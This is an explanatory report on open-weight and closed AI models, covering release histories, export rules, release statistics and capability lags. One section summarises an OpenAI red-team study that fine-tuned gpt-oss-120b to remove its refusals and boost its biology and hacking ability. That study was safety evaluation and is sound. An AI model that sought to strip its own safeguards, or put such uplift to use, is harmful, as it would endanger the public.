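Chinese developers cannot legally import Nvidia's best chips without a US licence, but they could rent them in data centres in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. Advanced chips now need a licence if they go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

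The Business Times reports in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Z.ai has prepared for such a shortage by adapting GLM-5 to run on seven kinds of Chinese chip, including Huawei's. This helps it serve customers, but training a new model on those chips is harder.

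The rule could therefore slow Chinese releases without making them less open. A company with even fewer chips for serving customers has more reason to let others host its models, provided it can charge them. Moonshot already has a licence that makes hosts pay, while DeepSeek gave up that option for R1 by choosing the MIT licence.

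## OpenAI and Anthropic: closed flagships and one open release

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private. Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model. OpenAI published the weights of its early language models through GPT-2 in 2019, but did not do so again for a language model until August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, a pair of models weaker than the best one it was selling.

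### GPT-2's release in stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld it and published only a version with 124 million. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company worried people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. It knew that some researchers could build the same model themselves, but hoped to give the field time to discuss what was safe to publish.

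In May OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters and adopted a policy of staged release, under which it would publish larger versions one at a time and watch how people used each before deciding on the next. A 774-million-parameter version followed in August. By then, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University had also found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected the better GPT-2 samples.

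OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). Larger models from other developers were already available. OpenAI wanted to help people build detectors for GPT-2's text and to complete its trial of staged release.

MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers considered the delay a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse by November, so it had probably overestimated the danger. But it was not yet selling access to a language model, so the delay is hard to explain as a way of protecting sales.

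### GPT-3 and GPT-4

That changed with GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI did not publish. It gave three reasons when it opened its API in June 2020: sales would pay for its research, few outsiders could afford to run such a large model, and an API let it respond to misuse. It did publish a paper describing GPT-3's size, design and training data. Meta relied on those details when it copied the model as OPT-175B.

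With GPT-4, in March 2023, OpenAI also stopped publishing details of how it built its models. The GPT-4 technical report gave test scores but left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Keeping a training method secret does not stop people from misusing the finished model, so the safety argument must be that the details would help other developers build something equally powerful. Secrecy would slow those developers whether OpenAI was worried about safety or competition, and the report does not show which reason mattered more.

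### Why OpenAI published weights again

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, a Reddit user asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about releasing model weights. Altman replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that the matter was not the company's highest priority (quoted in Willison, 2025).

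Two months later, Altman announced that OpenAI would publish an open-weight model. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that DeepSeek was only part of the reason. Business customers also wanted models they could inspect and adapt, and OpenAI's shrinking lead made it harder to justify keeping everything closed. OpenAI then postponed the release twice, the second time to run more safety tests.

OpenAI also emphasised customers it could not easily serve through its API. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes early partners running the models on their own premises to protect data. OpenAI hoped to reach smaller organisations and poorer countries, and wanted people around the world to build on American models. But it recommended its paid API to anyone who needed image input or built-in tools, and did not offer gpt-oss through that API at launch. OpenAI could therefore reach new users without releasing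 the weights of the models that earned it the most money.

### How gpt-oss compared with OpenAI's closed models

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025 under Apache 2.0. Both are mixture-of-experts models. The larger has 117 billion parameters, 5.1 billion of them active, and the smaller has 21 billion, with 3.6 billion active. OpenAI stored most of the weights at about four bits each, so the larger model fits on one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and the smaller runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes.

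Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). At the $2 per hour DeepSeek assumed for V3, the training would cost about $4.2 million. Like DeepSeek's figure, this estimate excludes salaries and earlier research.

OpenAI's strongest widely used reasoning model that day was o3, and o4-mini was a cheaper alternative. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that gpt-oss-120b matched or beat o4-mini at competitive programming, general problem solving and using software tools. In the model card, it wrote more cautiously that the model "approaches" o4-mini. The difference depended on the task:

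- On exam questions in 14 languages, gpt-oss-120b scored 81.3%, compared with 85.2% for o4-mini and 88.8% for o3. In Yoruba, the gap between gpt-oss-120b and o3 was almost 16 points.
- On realistic health conversations, gpt-oss-120b nearly matched o3 and did much better than o4-mini.
- On obscure facts, it answered 16.8% of questions correctly and 78.2% wrongly. The figures for o4-mini were 23.4% and 75.0%.

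Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b was impressive mainly because it performed well for its small size. It scored 80.1% on GPQA Diamond, almost nine points more than the original R1, with about a sixth as many parameters. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored 62.4%, slightly below the 64.2% of GLM-4.5, which has about three times as many parameters. Two days after releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which replaced o3 as its flagship.

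A company building a product on gpt-oss gets somewhat weaker protection against its own users. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss-120b kept a developer's hidden instructions secret 83% of the time, compared with 99% for o4-mini. But users can read the model's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show for its closed models. OpenAI avoided training the models to make that reasoning look acceptable, so that developers and researchers could monitor it for signs of misbehaviour.

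### Fine-tuning gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, its researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as capable of harm as they could, a process they called malicious fine-tuning. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, they objected that developers had usually judged the safety of an open-weight model by how often the released version refused harmful requests, even though an attacker can change the model after downloading it.

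OpenAI's researchers imagined a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to train a similar model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss-120b to comply with harmful requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model did no worse on general tests. They then trained one version for biology and another for hacking. The biology version practised on expert-level questions and learned to make better use of a web browser. The hacking version practised on 264 competition puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed system. OpenAI has kept both versions private.

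Wallace and colleagues tested whether either version reached "High" capability under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They used o3 as a reference point because OpenAI had judged it to be below High. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 with its refusals removed. They also compared the biology version with three Chinese open-weight models: an updated R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

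Wallace and colleagues present most of their scores in charts. The website Paper Notes lists the scores as numbers in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They appear below with OpenAI's baselines for human experts.

| Biology test | gpt-oss-120b, original | gpt-oss-120b, fine-tuned | o3 | Best Chinese model | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 68.0% | 75.7% | 76.9% | 74.6% | 80% |
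| Long answers about biological threats | 0% | 71.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% | 20% |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published lab procedures) | 26.5% | 28.2% | 39.2% | 23.8% | 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished procedures) | 23.0% | 25.7% | 32.2% | 18.4% | 36.4% |

The figures in the first row are uncertain. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the fine-tuned model was one point ahead of o3 on that test, but o3 also ranks first in OpenAI's model card. The difference is too small to matter either way.

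Fine-tuning had by far its largest effect on the long answers, where the original model had scored zero because it refused to answer. Training the model to comply raised its score to 62.5%, and the browser and extra biology training added only nine points. The fine-tuned model was still far worse than experts at finding the cause of a failed experiment, even with extra practice. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than R1 with a browser.

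The hacking version improved even less. On professional-level puzzles, its gain was within the margin of error, and it scored three points below o3. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them. They also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, and none completed an attack without hints. Most failures came from general faults, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach, and more practice at hacking did not fix these faults.

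### What OpenAI concluded from the study

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not advance them significantly. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group agreed that the fine-tuned versions were below High, and the company released the models.

How gpt-oss compared with other open-weight models depended on timing. When SecureBio did its tests, R1 was the strongest open-weight model available, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b generally beat it. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while the work was under way, and OpenAI relied on them to show that gpt-oss added little. If OpenAI had published a month earlier, the same model would have looked like a larger step. Wallace and colleagues recognised that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could together reach a dangerous level.

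The researchers did not fine-tune the Chinese models or give them the same tools, so the table probably understates what an attacker could get out of those models. This strengthens the conclusion that gpt-oss added little. The study gives less assurance about how dangerous gpt-oss could become in absolute terms, because the researchers used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and a better-equipped attacker might have got further.

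### The outside reviewers' criticisms

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its methods before the release: SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. Together they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. It rejected a request to retest everything with a method that picks the best of several attempts, because its partial trials had suggested little benefit.

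METR's main criticism was about how OpenAI defined "High" capability. METR (2025) asked OpenAI for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI first replied that it made a "holistic" judgement, and later said that it had set thresholds internally before testing. It did not show METR the thresholds or explain how it had chosen them.

The missing criteria matter because the results in biology were close. METR pointed out that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests but ProtocolQA. One recommendation was to leave ProtocolQA out of the thresholds because it reflects real laboratory work imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it because removing it would have left a major gap. TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI added in response to the reviewers, supports the judgement that o3 was below expert level, but the gap was only about four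 points.

METR was also limited in what it could examine. It could only make recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 working days, and it did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI made it remove a reference to differences between the study's draft and final versions.

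The study is fairly good evidence that gpt-oss-120b was no more dangerous than o3 overall. OpenAI used its best training methods, yet the fine-tuned versions scored below o3 on most of the company's tests and about level with it on SecureBio's. Outsiders had much less evidence for judging whether o3 itself was safely below the High threshold.

### Further weights since August 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models based on gpt-oss that check text against a developer's own safety rules. It has not followed gpt-oss with an open-weight model near the frontier. The new models OpenAI announced between late September and early November 2026 were versions of GPT-6 and an image generator, all closed. By then Anthropic had not published the weights of any Claude model.

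### Anthropic's reasons

Seven people signed OpenAI's original GPT-2 announcement. Three of them, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, left to help found Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, still argues that developers should find out what a model can do before they publish it.

He set out his position in July 2026, after the launch of Kimi K3 led US officials to consider restricting Chinese models. eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* reports that more than 50 technology companies backed an open letter against broad limits on open-weight models. OpenAI later backed it too. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only frontier developer that declined to sign.

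In a statement published by Anthropic, Amodei denied that the company had ever called for a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed that they strengthen competition and give customers more control. But he thought powerful open-weight models could be riskier than closed ones, because safeguards are hard to apply, developers cannot monitor use and nobody can withdraw the weights.

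Amodei also disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. His main counterexample came from biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using easily obtained materials, while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute. He therefore wanted governments to require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and to use the results to judge how risky open weights are. The difference in speed is plausible, but it does not show how much any particular model would help an attacker, which the tests would have to measure.

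Anthropic gives selected organisations access to powerful models that it hosts, rather than publishing their weights. The Next Web cites Project Glasswing, which gives vetted organisations early access to Anthropic's hacking-capable models so they can find and repair security flaws. This lets defenders use the models first, though Anthropic decides which organisations can take part.

### Protecting Claude's weights from theft

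These arguments depend on nobody stealing the weights. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter rules, called ASL-3, to its new model Claude Opus 4. The company could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, though it had not established that the model was dangerous.

The rules include more than 100 security measures. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the files are so large, this limit gives security staff time to notice a theft. At one megabyte per second, copying a model as large as Kimi K3 would take 18 days. Anthropic designed the rules to stop most attackers, including criminal groups, but not the most capable governments or sophisticated insiders.

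### Does secrecy mainly protect revenue?

Critics of Anthropic point out that it would keep its weights private for business reasons even if releasing them were harmless. Anthropic earns most of its money by selling access to Claude, and any cloud company could sell that access if it had the weights. One critic quoted by The Next Web wrote that open weights compete with Anthropic's "corporate economic strategy".

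Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned that the closer scrutiny of open models Anthropic supports could protect the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible, but agrees that restrictions may favour large AI companies and says they would not stop sophisticated attackers.

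*Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a 2026 letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, objects to closed models for reasons beyond money. It argues that Anthropic and the US government had both shown they could restrict what others do with frontier models, and that businesses and countries were now looking for AI that nobody could take away from them. The export-control order of June 2026 supports this, because Anthropic's customers had no copies of the two suspended models that they could keep running. Anthropic did not choose that interruption, but it was possible only because the models were closed.

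Amodei wrote that he had never aimed to protect American companies from competition, and he did oppose a ban that would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors from the US market. But the measures he prefers would also help Anthropic. Tighter chip controls and action against distillation would slow Chinese developers, and large companies can afford mandatory tests more easily than small ones. The companies on the other side had interests too. Nvidia, whose chief executive led the open letter, sells chips to anyone who wants to run a downloaded model.

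Safety is a reasonable explanation for keeping Anthropic's newest models closed, but not its older ones. The Claude models from 2023 are far weaker than Kimi K3, which anyone can download, so publishing them would add very little danger. Anthropic still has the files, since it promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it had released for public use. Such models would be a public good by Amodei's description. He gives no reason in his statement for withholding them, but the most likely one is that Anthropic wants to keep its designs from competitors.

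## How the share of open-weight releases changed, and what separates the developers

At the end of 2024, three of eleven leading developers let outsiders download the best model they offered to the public. A year later, five did. The trend across all releases is less clear, because researchers used different lists and different definitions of "open", and some of their results show opposite trends.

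### Flagships at the end of each year

The table shows each developer's flagship model on 31 December. "Open" means anyone could download the weights under a permissive licence. "Restricted" means outsiders could get the weights only by applying or by accepting a licence with extra conditions. A dash means the developer had not yet launched a model of this kind.

| Developer | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
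|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Closed (GPT-3.5) | Closed (GPT-4) | Closed (o1) | Closed (GPT-5.2) |
| Anthropic | Closed (unreleased) | Closed (Claude 2.1) | Closed (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Closed (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Google | Closed (PaLM) | Closed (Gemini) | Closed (Gemini) | Closed (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| xAI | – | Closed (Grok-1) | Closed (Grok 2) | Closed (Grok 4.1) |
| Meta | Restricted (OPT-175B) | Restricted (Llama 2) | Restricted (Llama 3.1 405B) | Restricted (Llama 4 Maverick) |
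| Mistral | – | Open (Mixtral 8x7B) | Restricted (Large 2) | Open (Large 3) |
| DeepSeek | – | Restricted (DeepSeek LLM) | Restricted (V3) | Open (V3.2) |
| Alibaba | – | Closed (Tongyi Qianwen 2.0) | Closed (Qwen2.5-Plus) | Closed (Qwen3-Max) |
| Moonshot AI | – | Closed (Kimi) | Closed (Kimi) | Restricted (Kimi K2 Thinking) |
| Z.ai | Restricted (GLM-130B) | Closed (ChatGLM) | Closed (GLM-4-Plus) | Open (GLM-4.7) |
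| Baidu | Closed (Ernie 3.0 Titan) | Closed (Ernie 4.0) | Closed (Ernie 4.0 Turbo) | Closed (Ernie 5.0) |

Several entries are close calls. For 2022, the table classifies Google by PaLM, the strongest language model it had announced, which it did not release that year. The public could download only much weaker Google models such as UL2, so marking Google as open would be misleading. The table applies the same rule to Anthropic, which had not yet launched Claude. Mistral counts as open in 2023 because of Mixtral, although that December it began testing a stronger closed model, Mistral Medium, with some API customers.

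DeepSeek's classification depends on the date chosen. It published V3 under a custom licence in the last week of 2024 and R1 under the MIT licence on 20 January 2025, so a table for the end of January would show it as open. Kimi K2 Thinking is classed as restricted only because very large products built on it must display its name.

Alibaba is the hardest developer to classify. In 2023 and 2024, its best hosted models were only slightly ahead of the largest ones it published. It presents Qwen3-Max as its flagship for 2025, but that model scores 144.9 on the Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score, while the downloadable Qwen3-235B-A22B of July 2025 scores 145.8, a difference well within the margin of error. If the published models counted as flagships, Alibaba would be classified as restricted in 2023 and 2024 and open in 2025.

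On either reading, most of the change came in 2025. No flagship had a permissive licence at the end of 2024, and at least three had one a year later. But the table covers only flagships, so it omits OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma and most of Alibaba's Qwen models. Including them would require a count of releases.

### Two counts from Stanford

The best-known counts come from the AI Index, an annual report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* uses Ecosystem Graphs, a Stanford database of foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. The *AI Index Report 2026* uses Epoch AI's shorter list of "notable" models.

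| Year | Foundation models: open | Notable models: unrestricted open weights | Notable models: API access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9 of 27 (33.3%) | – | – |
| 2022 | 32 of 72 (44.4%) | 30 of 91 (33%) | – |
| 2023 | 98 of 149 (65.8%) | 22 of 119 (18%) | 20 of 119 (17%) |
| 2024 | – | 15 of 98 (15%) | 30 of 98 (31%) |
| 2025 | – | 26 of 95 (27%) | 45 of 95 (47%) |

The 2026 edition states only the API figure for 2025 in its text. The other figures for notable models come from chart labels, matched to years by their order, so they are less certain. The chart also has too few labels for restricted and non-commercial releases to give a yearly total for all open-weight releases.

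The open share of foundation models doubled in two years. The number of open models tripled from 2022 to 2023, while the number of other foundation models rose only from 40 to 51. Among notable models, unrestricted open weights became less common until 2024 and then partly recovered. API access grew steadily and was the most common type of release in 2025.

In 2023, the open share was 65.8% in one series and the unrestricted share was 18% in the other. Joining the first series to the second would therefore show a collapse in openness after 2023 even if none occurred.

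Much of the difference comes from which models are on each list. Ecosystem Graphs is meant to cover the whole field, though Stanford HAI warns that it may miss models from China and South Korea. Epoch AI selects models that advanced the state of the art, gathered more than 1,000 citations, attracted many users, mattered historically or cost over a million dollars to develop. A large company's flagship usually qualifies, but small models from universities and start-ups, which are more likely to be downloadable, often do not. Epoch's list also includes specialised systems, such as Google's geometry solver AlphaGeometry.

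The two sources also categorize models differently. Stanford HAI's 2024 edition gives Llama 2 as its example of an open model, while Epoch AI lists it under "restricted use", so it would not appear in the unrestricted column.

Both lists also change after publication. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) counted 61 notable models for 2024. The next edition, a year later, counted 98 for 2024 because Epoch had added more models. The figures for 2025 will probably change in the same way.

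Later additions to Ecosystem Graphs can change a result considerably. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) used a March 2025 copy of the database and found that after 2019 fully open models never made up more than 45–50% of a year's releases. By then the database held more than 180 models for 2023, up from 149. Even if all 98 open models kept that label and every addition was closed, the open share for 2023 would still be about 54%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from stricter labelling, since Cebrian and colleagues put "community" licences such as Llama 2's in a separate class, and models with unstated terms in another.

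### What counts as open

Of the 61 notable models in the 2025 edition, seven had unrestricted open weights, eleven had open weights with restrictions on use, and six had open weights for non-commercial use only. The open share for 2024 was therefore 11%, 30% or 39%, depending on whether "open" covers the first group, the first two or all three. The 39% figure matches the usual meaning of open-weight, though the 11% figure is closer to what a company wants to know before it builds a product.

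Labelling individual models is also difficult. Epoch AI lists Google's Gemma 4 as restricted and gpt-oss-120b as unrestricted, although both have the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use. Google's terms restricted the first three generations of Gemma, so Epoch may have carried that label over to Gemma 4. Epoch also lists Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as restricted and Kimi K2.5 as unrestricted, even though both have the MIT licence with the added naming rule.

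These errors are small in a database of more than 3,500 models. But the AI Index counted only 95 notable models for 2025, so changing one model's label moves a category's share by about one percentage point. Labelling errors alone could therefore produce a change of two or three points from one year to the next. The rise in unrestricted weights from 15% to 27% in 2025 is too large to come entirely from such errors, and it fits what DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral did that year.

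### Counts that come out near half

Other researchers have arrived at figures close to 50%. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) stud`how bond prices moved around 47 major releases between late 2022 and August 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. Björkegren started from an earlier list of mostly closed models and deliberately added open ones, so the even split partly reflects his choices. He also left out Moonshot and Z.ai because their releases for English-speaking users were less significant.

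The OECD's *AI openness* reports that open-weight models made up more than half of the foundation models commercially available in April 2025. Its data cover models that cloud companies offer to customers. This method probably favours open-weight models, because any cloud company can offer one if the licence allows it, while offering a closed model requires the developer's agreement.

Epoch AI's older page *Large-Scale AI Models* reports that almost half of the models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP (about a third of GPT-3's training compute) had downloadable weights. Most of these downloadable models used less than 10²⁴ FLOP, much less than the largest closed models.

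None of these figures measures how many models are released with their training data. Longpre and colleagues found that such models made up a shrinking share of downloads.

The Stanford series are compatible if many new organisations published models that few people noticed. This seems to have happened in 2023, when 95 developers released their first foundation model, by Cebrian and colleagues' count. A newcomer without customers loses little by publishing its weights. Open weights therefore became more common across the field, while an API became the usual way to release the models that attracted the most attention.

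### Comparing models by training compute

A count gives a small model the same weight as a flagship. One way to allow for size is to compare training compute. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, a closed model from July 2025, and that OpenAI used 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train gpt-oss-120b, released a month later. The ratio is

5.0 × 10²⁶ ÷ 4.9 × 10²⁴ ≈ 102

so by these estimates the closed model took about a hundred times as much compute.

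The true ratio could be very different. Epoch AI labels the gpt-oss figure "confident", meaning accurate to within a factor of 3, and the Grok figure "speculative", meaning within a factor of 30. If Grok's figure is 30 times too high and gpt-oss's is 3 times too low, the two models took almost the same compute. If the errors run the other way, the ratio is about 9,000. Both extremes are unlikely, but "much more compute" is better supported than "a hundred times".

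OpenAI reported using 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which allows a rough check on the smaller figure. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second, so the total at full speed would be 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Large training runs usually achieve less than half of peak speed, so Epoch's estimate looks a little high unless OpenAI did much of the arithmetic with eight-bit numbers, which these chips process twice as fast. Either way, the error is probably within the stated factor of 3. xAI has published nothing comparable for Grok 4.

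Even an exact ratio would overstate the difference in ability. The table adds six other models from Epoch's data, with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (updated) | July 2025 | Open | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 145.8 |
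| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 146.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | Open | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148.2 |

Grok 4 scored 6.6 points higher than gpt-oss-120b, but Epoch's error ranges for the two overlap. Alibaba's updated Qwen3 model, released the same month as Grok 4, scored within two points of it with about a hundredth of the estimated compute.

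One reason is that extra compute brings diminishing returns, as DeepMind's Chinchilla formula implies. Developers also learn to use compute more efficiently. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored almost 15 points higher than GPT-4, with less than a quarter of GPT-4's estimated training compute. Distillation can also save compute.

The comparison is more useful for showing how much compute developers were willing or able to use. The five open models in the table came from five developers in two countries, and each took between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about an eighth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. The open-weight models of late 2025 were better than Llama, but their developers had not matched the size of Meta's training run.

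### Do developers publish because they are behind?

A company with the best model can charge a high price for access, while one with a weaker model earns less from selling it and may gain more from the attention and users that free weights bring. By this account, the leading developers would be expected to keep their weights closed and the others to publish them.

At the end of 2025, the three leading flagship models were all closed: OpenAI's scored 153.7 on Epoch AI's index, Google's 153.5 and Anthropic's 149.9. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Mistral had lower-scoring models and published their weights. Many of the companies behind the leaders are also short of computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as Z.ai and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, combined.

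xAI, Alibaba and Baidu do not fit. Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max scored below Claude Opus 4.5, and their developers kept them closed. xAI was further behind in 2023, when it launched Grok-1 as a closed chatbot, and Moonshot and Z.ai also kept their flagships closed through 2023 and 2024. So being behind makes publication more likely but does not guarantee it.

Mistral's changes are more informative because most other things about the company stayed the same. It restricted Large 2 in 2024, when the model was within four points of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Epoch's index. It released Large 3 under Apache 2.0 at the end of 2025, when the model ranked only sixth among open models. Meta went the other way, closing its flagship in April 2026 as it caught up with its competitors.

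### Income from other businesses

A company that doesn't earn its money by selling models can afford to give them away. Zuckerberg gave this reason for releasing Llama, and it also fits DeepSeek, which began with money from a hedge fund.

Google, Alibaba and Baidu kept their flagship models closed even though they had big businesses outside AI models. Mistral, Moonshot and Z.ai published their flagships' weights, although they depend on selling models and related services. Of the four large technology companies in the table, only Meta made its flagship's weights available to outsiders at the end of every year.

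Other income does help explain which smaller models companies publish. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares the releases of OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma to how established software companies responded to open-source competition in the 1990s. Such companies can offer the free product themselves and still make money from the infrastructure, tools and customer relationships around it. Alibaba, with its cloud business, fits this description even better than OpenAI. On this view, a developer keeps closed the models it can sell directly and publishes those that help it sell something else. Mistral and Moonshot now try to make money directly from models they publish, by charging companies that host them.

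### China and the United States

Björkegren observes that Chinese developers tend to publish their weights, while many American ones do not. At the end of 2025, three of the five Chinese developers in the table (DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai) had published the weights of their flagship models, compared with one of the five American developers (Meta). Mistral, the only European developer in the table, had also published its flagship's weights.

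But DeepSeek was the only one of the same five Chinese developers that had published its flagship at the end of 2023, and again at the end of 2024. Nationality therefore cannot explain why Moonshot and Z.ai began publishing theirs in 2025. The success of R1, the chip shortage and foreign distrust of Chinese services explain it better. These pressures affect Chinese companies much more than American ones, so a developer's country helps predict whether it published its flagship in 2025, even though it is not the cause. The sample is also tiny, so a single developer can change the result. The Chinese figure rises to four of five if Alibaba's published Qwen3 model counts as its flagship. After Meta's change in April 2026, no American developer in the table had a published flagship.

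### Safety policy

Anthropic fits this explanation best. OpenAI fits in part, since it cited misuse when it withheld GPT-2 but later published gpt-oss.

Safety is probably not the main reason developers keep models closed, because they don't withhold only the most dangerous ones. In 2023, xAI and Baidu kept models closed that were weaker than GPT-4, and Anthropic still withholds even its oldest models. RedMonk (2026) describes closing a model as a way to create scarcity that a vendor can profit from, and says theoretical safety concerns are at most part of the motive. OpenAI's timing supports this, since it stopped publishing its main language models when it began to sell access to them.

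Safety concerns seem to have affected how developers release weights more than whether they release them. OpenAI, Moonshot and Meta took extra precautions before releasing the weights of gpt-oss, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Muse Spark Open. Anthropic seems to be the only developer likely to have kept its newest models closed even without a commercial reason.

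## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The best closed models have nearly always scored higher than the best open-weight ones. Researchers usually express the difference as a capability lag, the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open-weight model matching it.

How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends heavily on the test and on the rule for deciding when one model has matched another. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, was about two months behind by one measure and eight by another.

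### Why Kimi K3.1 Pro was both 64 and 93 days behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates the lag for several major releases using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public on 4 November 2026, scored 337. The first publicly available closed model to score that high was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier.

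K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, 29 days after its release, so Raschka put the lag on that day at 93 days. The earlier figure of 64 days measures how late K3.1 Pro arrived and will not change. The 93 days measure how long ago a closed model first reached K3.1 Pro's level, so that figure grows by one every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models that day with 368 points, but it affects neither figure because both count from the first closed model that reached 337.

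The average lag is longer over all days than over release dates alone, because the lag grows each day until a new open-weight leader is released. If each new leader arrives L days late and remains the best open-weight model for T days, the lag rises from L to L + T before it drops again, so it averages L + T/2. With a release lag of 64 days and a new leader every 100 days, the average would be 114 days.

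The lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October, when the model was 52 days behind, but chose to publish the weights 12 days later, which brought the lag to 64 days.

### Epoch AI's estimates from 2024 to 2026

According to TIME, Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4 came out. Other closed developers were also slow to catch up. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for roughly a year, longer than any model since. The 16-month gap therefore partly reflects how far ahead of all other developers OpenAI was in 2023.

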